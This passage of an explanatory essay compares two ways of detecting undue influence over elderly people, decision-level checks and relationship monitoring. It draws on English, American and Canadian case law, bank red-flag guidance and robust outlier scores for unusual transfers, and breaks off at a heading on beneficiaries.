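# Detecting Undue Influence from Unusual Decisions Instead of Monitoring Relationships

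## What is the difference between checking decisions and watching relationships?

Undue influence is pressure, or an exploitation of trust, that makes a decision express another person's will instead of the decider's own. The idea comes from English law, where judges wanted a ground for undoing wills and gifts that were valid on paper. Francis Bacon heard one of the first cases as Lord Chancellor in 1617. A woman gained a hold over a weak old man by pretending affection and setting him against his relatives. He made a deed and a will in her favour, and she then used threats and cruelty to stop him from revoking them. Bacon declared both documents void. *Undue Influence* (Quinn, Goldman and colleagues, 2010), a study for the San Francisco court that handles wills and adult guardianship, uses the case to illustrate features that recur in later cases: poor health, dependence, false affection,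 and relatives portrayed as enemies.

Lawyers have never agreed on an exact definition of undue influence. Quinn and colleagues searched the probate codes of all fifty American states and found no clear definition. Psychiatrists also lack one when courts ask for their opinion, according to *Assessing Undue Influence* (2016), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law. California has since adopted a statutory definition, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, which describes undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". In *The New Undue Influence*, an ACTEC Foundation interview, law professor Reid Weisbord more briefly calls it "a soft form of coercion" by someone who exploits a position of trust, reliance or dominance.

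Ordinary persuasion leaves the decision with the person who makes it. In *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024), an English Court of Appeal case about a mother's will, Lord Justice Newey cited a Victorian judge's instruction to a jury that relatives may appeal to the affection, gratitude or pity of a testator (the maker of a will), who "may be led but not driven". Another judge said in 1885 that a coerced testator would say, if he could, "this is not my wish, but I must do it".

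A victim of fraud does what she wants to do, but on facts that someone has falsified, whereas undue influence needs no lie. Duress works through violence or threats, while undue influence also covers quieter pressure, such as the hold a carer can have over someone who cannot wash or cook without help. The American Restatement of contract law makes both distinctions, using the term "unfair persuasion", as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Undue Influence* (2016) explains. Martens (2012), in *Undue Influence*, describes European law similarly. Every legal system there has rules against fraud and duress, but a person can interfere with someone's freedom to decide without going as far as either.

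A person loses mental capacity when she can no longer understand or weigh a decision, whether or not anyone is pressuring her. Losing capacity makes her easier to influence, but people who still have it can be unduly influenced too. Quinn and colleagues describe *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, in which police arrested a Californian schoolteacher on a Saturday in 1964. His superiors came to his home the next day and pressed him to resign, and he signed. He later sued, pleading duress, fraud, mistake, incapacity and undue influence, and the appeal court held that only undue influence fitted what had happened.

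Spivack (2010), in *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, objects that in undue influence cases, courts are searching for a pure free will that nobody has. She borrows Aquinas's point that a man who hands his watch to an armed robber chooses to do so, because he would rather lose the watch than his life. If even he acts voluntarily in some sense, it is hard to say when a lonely widow's will is no longer "hers". This is a real problem for definitions based on an overborne will, but it seems less of a problem for the 1885 test, since the robbed man would say that giving up the watch was not his wish.

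### Two ways to look for it

The principal is the person whose interests and wishes a protector serves. The protector may be a bank, a lawyer, a relative or an AI assistant that acts for her.

Relationship monitoring means continually observing whom the principal sees, talks to and depends on, in order to spot undue influence. It starts before she has decided anything and has no natural end. It also covers other people, because to notice that one friend is cutting the principal off from her other friends, a protector has to know who they are and how often they used to call.

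A decision-level check starts only when the principal makes a decision that meets a rule, called a decision-level trigger. The rule specifies a feature of the decision, such as its size, its beneficiary or how much it differs from her past decisions. Until a decision meets the rule, the protector has no reason to look at her friendships. Then the protector examines that decision and the person who gains from it. This approach misses influence that has not yet led to such a decision.

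Professionals who deal with undue influence already divide along similar lines. Quinn and colleagues observe that courts usually judge one transaction, often in the distant past, while social workers and hospital staff deal with a process that is still under way. Some of what worries the social workers involves no transaction. Their examples include an adult son or daughter with a criminal history who convinces a frail parent that they should live together, and a carer who keeps an old person supplied with large amounts of alcohol. Checking wills and bank transfers would not detect either case until money moved. But social workers who step in early have to predict undue influence, and Quinn and colleagues report concern about whether anyone can do so accurately.

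Decisions can be checked earlier than courts check them. Spivack fairly complains that a doctrine about wills applies only after the testator has died, so it protects nobody from being robbed while alive. A bank that questions a transfer before the money leaves is also checking a decision, and it can prevent the loss.

### Red flags at the bank

In practice, banks use both kinds of evidence. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an advisory on elder financial exploitation in June 2022. It lists twelve "behavioral" red flags and twelve "financial" ones. The behavioral flags include a carer who will not let an older customer speak for herself or is reluctant to leave her side, and a customer who seems fearful or submissive. The financial flags include constant withdrawals from a previously dormant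 account with a large balance, an uncharacteristic attempt to wire a large sum, and the closing of an account without regard to the penalties.

Regulators still refer banks to this advisory. The Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Interagency Statement on Elder Financial Exploitation* summarises joint guidance from December 2024, which lists both "unusual behavior of an older adult or their caregiver" and "an unexpected, large wire transfer" from an account with no history of similar activity.

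The advisory's behavioral and financial lists do not correspond to relationship monitoring and decision checking. The behavioral list includes a sudden change in who manages the customer's money, for instance through a new power of attorney (the legal authority to act for someone else), which is a decision with a date and a signature. The financial list includes transfers to recipients with whom the customer has no in-person relationship, and a bank cannot apply that flag without learning something about the relationship.

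The behavioral flags also differ from monitoring in how staff observe them. A teller who notices a carer answering every question sees this at the counter during a transaction, without watching the customer elsewhere. So a protector can collect facts about a relationship as part of a decision-level check. The check differs from monitoring in when the observation starts and how much it covers.

Even so, a bank's suspicion may come from knowing a customer for a long time. FinCEN said in its *Advisory to Financial Institutions on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2011), the predecessor of the 2022 document, that banks are often quick to suspect exploitation because their staff are familiar with their elderly customers. That familiarity is a mild, unplanned form of watching. A protector without it has to learn what is normal for the principal in another way, most obviously from her past decisions.

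### Ruth's will

An invented case illustrates the difficulty. Ruth is 78. Her old will left 40% of her estate to her daughter, 40% to her son and 20% to her church. Her new will leaves 10% to each child, nothing to the church and 80% to a friend she met eight months ago. She has also sent the friend £40,000 and left the church after thirty years.

Any sensible set of triggers would flag this case. The transfer is large, the main beneficiary is new, and leaving the church is a value reversal, a decision that contradicts a commitment Ruth has long held and acted on. But different people would notice each part, with the solicitor seeing the will, the bank the £40,000 transfer, and the congregation Ruth's absence. No court would review her departure from the church by itself, and English courts would treat the transfer and the will differently. In *Rea*, Lord Justice Newey repeated the old rule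 that only coercion will invalidate a will, while the influence that counts as undue in a lifetime gift is "very different".

In one version of the events behind these decisions, the friend has isolated and frightened Ruth. The friend answers her telephone and tells callers that she is asleep. Ruth has heard many times that her children mean to put her in a home and that the people at church laugh at her. She depends on the friend for shopping and lifts, and the friend has hinted at leaving if Ruth does not show some gratitude. Ruth signs the new will because she is afraid of being alone.

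In the other history, Ruth has found a companion late in life. Her children are comfortably off and ring at Christmas. She stopped believing years ago but kept going to church because her husband had liked it. He is dead now, and she would rather spend Sundays walking with someone who makes her laugh. Her friend was about to lose a flat, and £40,000 from Ruth saved it. She has told nobody her reasons because she thinks they are her own business.

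The will, the bank record and the church's membership list are the same in both histories, so a test that uses only those records must give the same answer about both Ruths. A verdict of "influenced" or "not influenced" will therefore be wrong about one of them. The records can justify an inquiry but cannot settle it. Similarly, under California's statute, an inequitable result "without more" does not prove undue influence.

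A protector might next look at the factors a court must consider under the same statute, which are the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the influencer's tactics and the fairness of the result. Assessing fairness includes looking for any departure from what the person previously intended, which mostly means comparing decisions. Authority is a fact about the relationship. Tactics fall in between, because they include haste, secrecy and changes made at inappropriate times and places, which are all part of how a particular decision was made. The *Odorizzi* court had compiled a similar list, which included the use of several persuaders and the absence of an outside adviser. Ruth's solicitor could ask who booked the appointment and why it had to be this week without learning how Ruth spends her Sundays.

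Real cases resemble both of her histories, sometimes at once. Spivack describes Rose Lakatosh, an elderly American woman who lived alone and saw almost none of her family. Roger Jacobs befriended her in 1988, visited at least once a day, drove her to appointments and helped around the house. Within months she had given him power of attorney and made a will that left him all but $1,000 of a $268,000 estate. The court found undue influence. Yet Lakatosh had told the lawyer who drafted the will that Jacobs was an "angel of mercy", and Spivack thinks it far from clear that the relatives who had abandoned her deserved the money more. Spivack's sympathy for the will is hard to share fully, because the lawyer was Jacobs's second cousin, and Jacobs used the power of attorney to move more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend Lakatosh did not know, while Lakatosh lived in squalor with her taxes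 unpaid. But none of this is visible in how the will divided the estate, and Jacobs may also have given her real comfort.

The *Rea* case had the opposite outcome. Anna Rea, who was 85 and used a wheelchair, had a 1986 will that divided everything equally among her four children. In 2015 she left her house to her daughter Rita, who had lived with her and cared for her since 2009. Rita had made the appointment with the solicitor and sat in on the first meeting. The trial judge accepted that Anna had the mental capacity to make the will and that Rita had not defrauded her, but he concluded that Rita had coerced her. He relied on Anna's frailty and dependence, the sharp break with a will that had stood for almost thirty years, and Rita's forceful personality and unreliable evidence. Today's Wills and Probate's *Influencing the future* reports that the Court of Appeal allowed Rita's appeal. According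 to the law firm Myerson's *The Court of Appeal overrules the High Court decision on undue influence*, Lord Justice Newey held that Anna's dependence may have put Rita in a position to exert undue influence, but that no evidence showed she had done so. The law requires undue influence to be more probable than any other explanation, and Anna's gratitude to Rita was an obvious alternative.

Those judges knew far more about Anna and Rita than a bank would know about its customers, and they still disagreed. Neither detailed knowledge of a relationship nor a surprising will guarantees the right answer. American courts often consider both, presuming undue influence when a confidential relationship coincides with suspicious circumstances. ALI's *Idaho Supreme Court Adopts Property 3d Provision* (2024) reports one such case.

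In practice, Ruth's protector must work out what it can learn from the will, the transfer and the break with the church alone, and the least it must ask about the friend. It might only need to know the friend's position in Ruth's life, such as carer, adviser or the person who drafted the will. Or it might need to know what happened between them over the whole eight months.

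## How do courts infer undue influence from a suspicious transaction?

Undue influence usually happens in private. By the time a family disputes a will, the testator is dead, and a New Mexico court observed in 1924 that anyone else who was present usually has an interest in denying any wrongdoing. If judges required direct proof, almost no challenger could win. Many courts therefore let a challenger prove facts that leave more evidence, and infer undue influence from those facts.

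Courts use a presumption of undue influence, an inference that the party defending the transaction must answer with evidence. The conditions for raising this presumption are the closest thing the law has to a tested set of triggers.

### The American presumption

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" of the law that courts may adopt. Under its Restatement of property law, courts presume undue influence when the alleged wrongdoer had a confidential relationship with the donor and suspicious circumstances surrounded the preparation or signing of the document that made the gift. Justice Zahn (2022) adopted this rule for Idaho in *Gestner v. Divine*.

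"Confidential relationship" is a legal term for three kinds of relationship, which can overlap. In a fiduciary relationship, one person has a legal duty to act for the other, as a lawyer or a relative with power of attorney does. In a reliant relationship, the donor is used to following the other person's advice, as a patient follows a doctor's. A dominant-subservient relationship might exist between a hired carer and a feeble patient, or between an adult child and a feeble parent, but the Idaho case shows that it doesn't always.

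Marjorie Woodfin and her husband Donald set up a family trust in 1999, when each had two adult children from an earlier marriage. Donald's children were to split $100,000 in addition to receiving their shares of the remainder. He died in 2000. In May 2018, a few months before her own death at 92, Marjorie cut his children out and left everything to her daughter Julie. By then Marjorie was living in Julie's house, and Julie drove her to the lawyer's office and managed her online banking. In April 2017, Julie had moved $14,000 from Marjorie's account to her own, and she later described the money as loans. On the day of the change, Marjorie also signed a note, typed by Julie's daughter, saying that most of Marjorie's money had been spent on her care. The trust still held more than $450,000 when Marjorie died.

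Even so, the court found no confidential relationship and so no presumption of undue influence. Living with a daughter and depending on her for transport did not make Marjorie subservient. Her lawyer had talked to her alone, completed a four-page worksheet on her mental capacity, and raised the risk of undue influence with her. He recorded that she was "convincingly insistent" that Julie did not try to talk her into anything. Clergy saw nothing wrong in how Julie treated her, and other witnesses said Marjorie did as she liked, including skydiving.

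Donald's children also tried to prove undue influence without the presumption. In Idaho that requires four things: a person open to influence, an opportunity to influence her, a disposition to do so, and a result that indicates undue influence. They failed again, although the trial judge called the evidence on Julie's disposition close. On the result, Zahn repeated an older Idaho statement that an unnatural gift raises a "red flag of warning" and leads the court to examine the whole transaction closely. A good explanation can still dispel the suspicion. Julie had repeatedly taken her mother in, and in 2004 Marjorie had already given each of the four children more than $93,000 from the sale of the house she had shared with Donald.

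When a challenger does raise the presumption, its effect is easy to overstate. Chief Justice Chávez (2009), in *Chapman v. Varela*, explained how it works in New Mexico:

1. The challenger offers evidence of a confidential relationship and of suspicious circumstances. In a jury trial, the judge can then no longer end the case before the jury decides it.
2. The person defending the will must come forward with evidence in reply.
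3. The challenger still has to persuade the judge or jury that undue influence occurred, by "clear and convincing" evidence. Lawyers call this the burden of persuasion, and it never moves to the other side.
4. The defender's reply does not cancel the presumption. Under an older theory the presumption burst like a bubble once the defender answered it, but New Mexico has dropped that theory. The judge or jury may rely on the presumption or ignore it.

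The fourth step strengthens the rule because a judge may find undue influence without direct evidence of it, and an appeal court will let the finding stand if the evidence supported the two basic facts. In principle, then, the facts that justify asking whether there was undue influence can also be enough to find that there was. Chávez did not think this endangered people's freedom to leave their property as they wish, because he trusted judges and juries to prefer a well-supported explanation to a bare presumption.

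### What makes circumstances suspicious?

Courts have drawn up many lists of suspicious circumstances. New Mexico's has six entries. The 1966 Arizona decision *In Re Estate of McCauley* lists eight, including the confidential relationship itself. *When will a court consider suspicious circumstances in a Will?*, a note by the Canadian legal research company Alexi, gives another six that a New Brunswick court used in 2004. The twenty entries fall roughly into the following groups.

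| What the fact is about | New Mexico | Arizona | New Brunswick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | Unnatural or unjust gift; nothing given in return | Break with earlier statements and plans; unreasonable in view of the testator's circumstances and family | Significant change from the former will; will does not make sense |
| How the testator came to make it | Beneficiary helped to procure it; beneficiary kept it secret | Haste; concealment; beneficiary active in drafting and signing; false statements to the testator | Circumstances of preparation; beneficiary instrumental in preparation; coercion or fraud |
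| The relationship | Beneficiary dominated or controlled the testator | Confidential relationship | None listed |
| The testator's condition | Old age and weakness | Susceptibility to influence | Physical and mental impairment |

Nine of the twenty facts on the list concern how the testator came to make the will, six concern its contents and only two concern the relationship. This count understates how much relationships matter, because courts in New Mexico and Idaho require a confidential relationship in addition to anything on the list, and most of the facts about how a will came to exist concern what the beneficiary did. The contents are also hard to judge alone. American law calls a will "natural" if it provides for the people who would inherit if there were no will, so a judge has to know who the testator's relatives are before she can call a gift unnatural.

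Several of these facts have common innocent explanations. People put off making a will until their last illness and then sign in a hurry, and many keep their plans private. New Mexico's judges accept that no fact on their list is always suspicious or decides a case by itself.

### Two New Mexico wills

Two New Mexico Supreme Court decisions show which entries matter most in practice. In both cases, a trial judge had struck down the gift, and the Supreme Court accepted that the beneficiary and the testator had a confidential relationship. The Supreme Court restored one gift and let the judgment against the other stand.

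Frank Gersbach owned an eighty-acre farm, which he rented cheaply to a friend, Tom Warren. His 1979 will left everything to Mae, his wife of several decades. If she died before him, the farm would go to a military college, subject to Warren's option to buy it at 75% of its value. In 1985 he made a new will that left the farm, about half his estate, to Warren outright. The trial judge listed several grounds for suspicion, including the change from the 1979 will, the fact that Warren gave nothing in return, Frank's failing short-term memory, and some secrecy in how Frank described the change to Mae.

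Justice Minzner (1998), in *Gersbach v. Warren*, agreed that Frank and Warren had a confidential relationship, since they were close friends who talked often by telephone and Frank had told Warren where he hid cash around his house. But she rejected the inference of undue influence. She wrote that an earlier will is "of limited utility" in judging a later one, and this change enlarged a benefit that Warren already stood to receive. Only a beneficiary's secrecy counts, and nothing showed that Warren had known about the gift and concealed it. New Mexico's courts had never treated a testator's own secrecy as suspicious. That left "only the gift itself," which she held was not enough.

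Gregoria C de Baca had nine children. Her will of August 2002 left eight of them one dollar each, listed grievances against several, and gave the rest of the estate to her daughter Viola, who already held most of Gregoria's land under earlier deeds. Viola saw her mother daily, bathed her, paid her bills and held her power of attorney. She had bought a blank will form at a stationery shop and typed a document nearly identical to the one her mother later signed. Viola took her mother to a notary with an early version, and about a year and a half later asked a lawyer to redo it in the same words. Viola did not tell her siblings about the will, and they learned of it after Gregoria died.

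The Court of Appeals had upheld this will, reasoning that little of the evidence showed what Gregoria intended. Chávez reversed that decision, relying on Gregoria's health after a stroke and on Viola's part in producing the document, her dominance and her secrecy. The signs of dominance included Viola's disparaging remarks about the other children and evidence that she may have helped to dismiss a lawyer Gregoria had hired to look into the deeds.

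Chávez gave little weight to how the will divided the estate. Leaving nearly everything to one child out of nine was not unnatural in the legal sense, since Viola was a natural heir. Five witnesses testified that Gregoria had meant her son Gilbert to have the house, but Chávez discounted this because the house had passed by deed and not under the will. So a changed will was not enough to infer undue influence in *Gersbach*, and the court in the C de Baca case inferred it without one. The beneficiary's conduct separated the cases, since Viola wrote the will and hid it, while no evidence showed that Warren did either.

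The two opinions differ on what must be shown before a presumption of undue influence arises. Minzner wrote that the evidence must first justify an inference of misconduct. Chávez later called this a misstatement of New Mexico law, because a challenger who could show misconduct would not need a presumption, though he did not think the cases stating the rule this way had reached the wrong results. Under his rule, a friend who openly drives an ailing testator to the lawyer and suggests the will's terms could face the presumption even if he meant well.

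Courts in New Mexico and Idaho also gave different weight to evidence from professionals. Gregoria's lawyer saw her alone before she signed and later testified that Viola did not dominate her. So did her doctor and a psychologist. The trial judge was free to disbelieve all three, and evidently did. In Idaho, the lawyer's private meetings with Marjorie were a major reason the gift was upheld. The outcomes differed partly because appeal courts defer to the trial judge who heard the witnesses. The lawyers' work also differed. Marjorie's lawyer developed the changes with her over several months and kept detailed notes, whereas Gregoria's lawyer received a finished text from the woman who stood to gain.

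### Gifts that call for an explanation

English courts use a similar presumption for gifts and contracts, but they put more weight on the transaction. The classic case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined a Protestant sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave valuable railway stock to its head, Miss Skinner. Miss Allcard later left and sued to recover her property.

Lord Justice Cotton divided cases of undue influence over gifts into two classes. In the first, the donor proves that the recipient actually used influence to get the gift. In the second, their relationship around the time of the gift raises a presumption of influence. As *Winning an Undue Influence Case* quotes him, the recipient then loses the gift unless it was "the spontaneous act of the donor", made in circumstances that allowed her to exercise an independent will. Lord Justice Lindley added that,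 even in such a relationship, the recipient has to justify a gift only if it is so large that friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives cannot reasonably account for it. Miss Allcard would have won on this basis, but she had waited too long to sue.

Lindley also set a limit that applies to every decision-level check. He wrote that courts undo gifts to protect people from being victimised by others, and have never undone them merely because the giver was foolish. An imprudent decision can be a reason to look for another person's influence, but if nobody exerted any, the court has no grounds to interfere.

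The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restated the test in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). It heard eight appeals together, most of them involving a bank that wanted to repossess a home a wife had put up as security for her husband's business debts. Courts now ask whether a transaction "calls for explanation" because the relationship between the parties does not readily account for it. It is ordinary for a mother to pay off her son's mortgage, for example, but a court will want an explanation if she pays off her accountant's.

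A wife's guarantee of her husband's debts does not usually call for explanation in this sense, because wives have many ordinary reasons to support a family business, so courts do not usually presume undue influence from the guarantee alone. But the judges set a much lower threshold for banks. A bank is "put on inquiry" whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, and it must then take precautions, chiefly making sure that she gets independent advice. The bank must act if it knows that the borrower is her husband and that the loan is for his purposes, even if it knows nothing else about the marriage.

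The same case shows that the presumption only fills a gap in the evidence. In Mrs Etridge's own appeal, the trial judge had heard the witnesses and found no actual undue influence. Lord Hobhouse said her case therefore failed at the start, whatever a court might have presumed without that finding.

### Why wills are harder to challenge

English law has had no such presumption for wills. The challenger must prove coercion, as the children in *Rea* had to. According to the law firm Sinclair Gibson, honest advice from someone with influence over the giver can amount to undue influence over a lifetime gift, but the same advice would not invalidate a will. The firm adds that people now rarely make undue influence their main argument against a will. Judges have questioned gifts more readily, perhaps partly because a gift makes the giver poorer at once, while a will takes effect only when its maker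 dies.

Canada's Supreme Court took a similar position in *Vout v. Hay* (1995). As Alexi recounts, an 81-year-old farmer had left most of his estate to a young woman who had befriended him in his last few years and helped with chores on his farm. His family challenged the will, but the court upheld it. Under the Canadian rule, when circumstances are suspicious, the person defending a will must prove that the testator knew and approved of its contents and, if the suspicion concerns his mind, that he had mental capacity. The challenger must still prove undue influence.

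British Columbia has since changed this by statute. Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025), a Canadian law firm's article, explains that the will's defender must now disprove undue influence once the challenger shows that the testator depended on the alleged influencer, or that the relationship had "the potential for domination". This trigger is unusual because it depends only on the relationship, even if the will itself is ordinary. It could apply to many devoted carers, since almost anyone who looks after a frail person has some potential to dominate her.

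England may move towards the American approach. The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, concluded in May 2025 that undue influence over wills is too hard to prove. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), its report, explains that much of the evidence is circumstantial, so a court will probably find that someone persuaded the testator legitimately. The Commission recommends allowing courts to infer undue influence where the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it.

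According to Hull & Hull, the draft clause directs the court to consider any relationship of influence, the alleged influencer's conduct in relation to the will, and the circumstances in which the testator made it. The court could also consider other factors, but it could not infer undue influence if the evidence showed, on the balance of probabilities, that the testator acted free of coercion. The definition of undue influence would stay the same, so a beneficiary who had convinced the testator without coercion would still keep the gift.

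The main objection to making wills easier to challenge is that it weakens people's freedom to leave their property as they choose. New Mexico's Court of Appeals had the same worry in the C de Baca case. The British government welcomed the Commission's report but, according to Macfarlanes' *Modernising wills*, wanted to be sure that reform would not "compromise existing freedoms". In Rita Rea's case, her mother's dependence on her, Rita's part in arranging the new will and its break with the old one might well amount to reasonable grounds for suspicion. Rita would then have had to show that her mother acted freely, but what passes between a carer and her mother at home is as hard for the carer to prove as it is for her brothers to disprove. The Commission answers that the alleged influencer is best placed to explain her own part in the will. That is a fair answer about who rang the solicitor,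 but a less convincing one about what two people said to each other over six years.

The proposal had made little progress by late 2025. Six months after the report, the Law Society's *No will to act on wills reform* (2025) complained of "no movement from the government". It is unclear whether ministers have decided on it since.

### How much must a court know about the relationship?

Under every test described here except British Columbia's, a court can presume undue influence only if something is unusual about the transaction or how it came about, or if the law already treats the beneficiary's position as a warning. No test, including British Columbia's, lets a court presume undue influence from the transaction alone. California wrote this limit into its statutory definition of undue influence.

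But the court can need very little information about the relationship. Under section 21380 of California's Probate Code, a court presumes fraud or undue influence when a gift in a will or trust goes to the person who drafted the document, or to certain carers of a dependent adult who received it around the time they were providing care. The carer must then disprove the presumption, which is a heavier duty than New Mexico imposes. To apply the rule, a court needs to know the beneficiary's role and some dates, but not whether the beneficiary and the giver were close, who else visited, or what they talked about. The trigger for English banks also requires little information about the relationship. A confidential relationship takes more evidence to establish, and the Idaho court heard about Marjorie's friends, hobbies and faith before it decided that she had not been in one.

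Ruth's case would go differently under each rule. In New Mexico, a judge could find a confidential relationship in both of her histories, because Ruth trusts her friend and has given the friend a large sum. The 80% share and the break with the old will would then add little. The judge would want to know who chose the solicitor, who supplied the terms, and whether the friend knew about the will and hid it from the children. The friend's stories about the children would count as evidence of domination, as Viola's remarks did. In the history where Ruth is contented, her silence about her reasons would not count against the friend, because Ruth herself chose to keep them private.

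In England, the £40,000 gift would be easier to challenge than the will. If Ruth had come to rely on her friend's guidance, a court would ask whether ordinary motives could explain such a gift after so short a friendship. The threatened loss of the flat is an ordinary motive, but how well it explains the gift depends on whether £40,000 was a tenth of Ruth's savings or all of them. Her children would probably fail to overturn the will even in the frightening version of events, because only Ruth and the friend heard the hints about leaving. Under the Law Commission's clause, the friend would probably have to justify the will as well. In California, much would depend on whether Ruth counts as a dependent adult and whether shopping and lifts count as care.

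A protector could ask the same questions as a court but would lack the court's means of answering them. The trial judge in the C de Baca case heard Viola under oath, and her accounts of how the will came to exist contradicted each other. Doctors, lawyers and several of the children also gave evidence, and each side could challenge the other's. A bank clerk deciding whether to process a transfer hears only one side of the story, often from the person who will gain by it. But the clerk can still talk to the customer. Gregoria's children asked her about the deeds while she was alive, and she told them that she had never signed any.

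## How can a decision be recognised as out of character?

Before a bank clerk or solicitor questions Ruth about a decision, something has to mark it as worth asking about. A decision is unusual only when compared with something else, called a baseline. Bolton and Hand's *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002) notes that fraud detection tools compare what happened with what would be expected from an account's own history or from similar accounts. A protector can also compare a decision with commitments Ruth has stated, or skip comparison and check every large act that she could not undo.

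### What to compare a decision with

The obvious baseline is a person's own past decisions. Bolton and Hand report that many cardholders' total spending climbs in a nearly straight line, so a jump or a change of slope is worth checking. Some people keep one card for petrol and another for the supermarket, so a different kind of purchase on the petrol card stands out. This comparison assumes that the person's habits are fairly stable and that the past decisions were her own. Habits often change after a bereavement or a serious diagnosis, when people also become easier to influence.

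Stated commitments can cover decisions that a person has never made before. If Ruth once wrote that she would not sell her house while her brother lived in it, a protector can compare a sale with that statement even though she has never sold a house. The comparison assumes that she meant what she wrote and had this kind of situation in mind. Comparing a decision with a person's commitments can also give the opposite answer from comparing it with their past. Miss Allcard's gift of railway stock to the head of her sisterhood was out of line with her earlier life, but her recent vow of poverty required it.

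Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, use similar people as the baseline. They match each credit card account with others that have behaved like it, assume that the group will continue to behave alike, and flag an account whose behaviour departs sharply from the group's. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) contrasts this with break point analysis, which looks for a change within a single account. A peer group helps when everyone's behaviour changes at once. At Christmas, for example, Ruth's spending may be high for her but normal for the season.

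Inheritance law uses a similar baseline. Law professor Bennardo (2025) points out that the law is supposed to let people choose their beneficiaries freely, yet it favours some as the "natural objects" of a person's bounty. A judge who calls a will unnatural is comparing it with what most families do. This disadvantages people with unusual lives, such as a woman whose closest companion for forty years was a friend.

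A protector that checks every large irreversible act needs no baseline. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) explains that banks in the United States must report every currency transaction over $10,000, whoever makes it. The English rule on wives' guarantees likewise applies however often a wife has given one before. Such a rule assumes only that the stakes justify the trouble of asking. It has no baseline for anyone to corrupt, and a customer has less reason to feel accused by a question that everyone gets. But it will hold up many ordinary house purchases, and anyone who knows the limit can stay below it.

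Protectors can combine these comparisons. *Descriptive Analytics for Fraud Detection*, a textbook chapter, allows the norm to be the average customer at one moment, the same customer over time, or a mix of both. For Ruth, the best choice depends on whether the protector is looking at the transfer, the will or her departure from the church.

### Transfers

Payments are the easiest decisions to measure because people make so many of them. The basic tool is a deviation score:

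score = (amount − usual amount) ÷ usual spread

The usual amount is normally the average, and the usual spread is normally the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical payment lies from the average. A common rule flags scores above 3. *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (Rouhollahi, 2021) reports that banks' anti-money-laundering software relies mainly on thresholds of this kind.

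Suppose Ruth's last nine transfers were £100, £150, £200, £200, £250, £250, £300, £300 and £400, and she then sends her friend £40,000. If the protector calculates the average and spread from all ten payments, the £40,000 scores only 2.85, and the rule lets it through. This happens because, as Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) explain in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, an extreme value raises the average and, above all, the spread against which the rule measures it. With n values, no score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 when n is ten, so a transfer of £4 million would have passed too.

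The protector can avoid this ceiling by leaving the new payment out of the calculation, but an old outlier can still hide a new one. If Ruth paid a legitimate £12,000 bill for a new roof two years ago, adding that payment to the other nine raises her average to £1,415 and her spread to about £3,720. A new gift of £10,000 would then score 2.3 and go undetected.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a version that resists outliers. It replaces the average with the median, the middle value when the payments are in order of size. It replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the middle value of the distances from the median:

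score = 0.6745 × (amount − median) ÷ MAD

The constant puts the score on roughly the same scale as the ordinary score when the data follow a bell curve. The suggested cutoff is 3.5. Ruth's median is £250 and her MAD is £50, with or without the roof. The £40,000 transfer now scores 536, and the £10,000 gift scores over 130.

This version has the opposite weakness. Ruth's payments are so regular that it flags anything above about £510, including a generous wedding present. If more than half her payments were identical standing orders, the MAD would be zero and the score could not be calculated, because it is divided by the MAD. A sensible trigger should therefore also ignore payments below a minimum, such as a share of her savings, whatever their score. Payments also tend to include many small amounts and a few large ones, and Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that a method designed for a bell curve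 will label ordinary values in such data as outliers. Scoring the logarithm of each amount reduces the problem, because the score then reflects how many times larger than usual a payment is.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin intend the score to pick out values for investigation. Similarly, Rouhollahi writes that in banks, software finds "unusual" transactions and investigators then decide which are "suspicious".

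### Does context improve a transfer score?

The same transfer may deserve more attention on a day when the person is less able to protect herself. Akter, Al Amin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a computer simulation in *Medication-Aware Financial Exploitation Detection for Alzheimer's Patients Using Edge-Aware Interaction Risk Modeling*. They generated 45 days of records for 180 invented patients, with 8,100 medication entries and 30,855 transactions. When a patient missed a daily dose, a "vulnerability window" opened two hours after the scheduled time and lasted twelve hours.

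Akter and colleagues scored each transaction on four financial measures: how far the amount exceeded the patient's usual amount (using the median and median absolute deviation), whether the seller was new to the patient, whether payments had come in a burst, and whether the hour was odd. One statistical model used only these measures. Another also included whether the patient had missed a dose, and could weight each financial measure differently when that happened. They trained the models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

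| Result on unseen patients | Financial measures only | With missed doses as context |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation caught, all transactions | 156 of 270 (58%) | 173 of 270 (64%) |
| False alarms, all transactions | 198 | 274 |
| Share of flags that were correct, all transactions | 44% | 39% |
| Exploitation caught inside vulnerability windows | 74% | 91% |
| Share of flags that were correct inside windows | 49% | 43% |

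The gain inside the windows is large, but it comes with more false alarms. Overall, the second model caught 17 more cases and raised 76 more false alarms, or between four and five for each extra case. Inside the windows, it raised about two and a half for each extra case. The purely financial model scored slightly higher overall on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, with 0.50 against 0.48.

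These figures are weak evidence about real patients, because Akter and colleagues programmed their simulator to make exploitation more likely after a missed dose. In the simulated data, 13% of transactions inside the windows were exploitative, compared with 2.9% outside. The experiment shows that a model can recover this pattern when it exists, but not that missed doses make exploitation more likely in real life. Akter and colleagues themselves describe the study as a controlled test of a concept.

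The simulation is also a poor match for undue influence because every exploitative transaction in it went to a seller the patient had not used before, and novelty was by far the strongest signal. Such a model would not classify someone like Viola, who paid her mother's bills and saw her daily, as new. It would classify Ruth's friend as new only at the first payment.

### Beneficiaries

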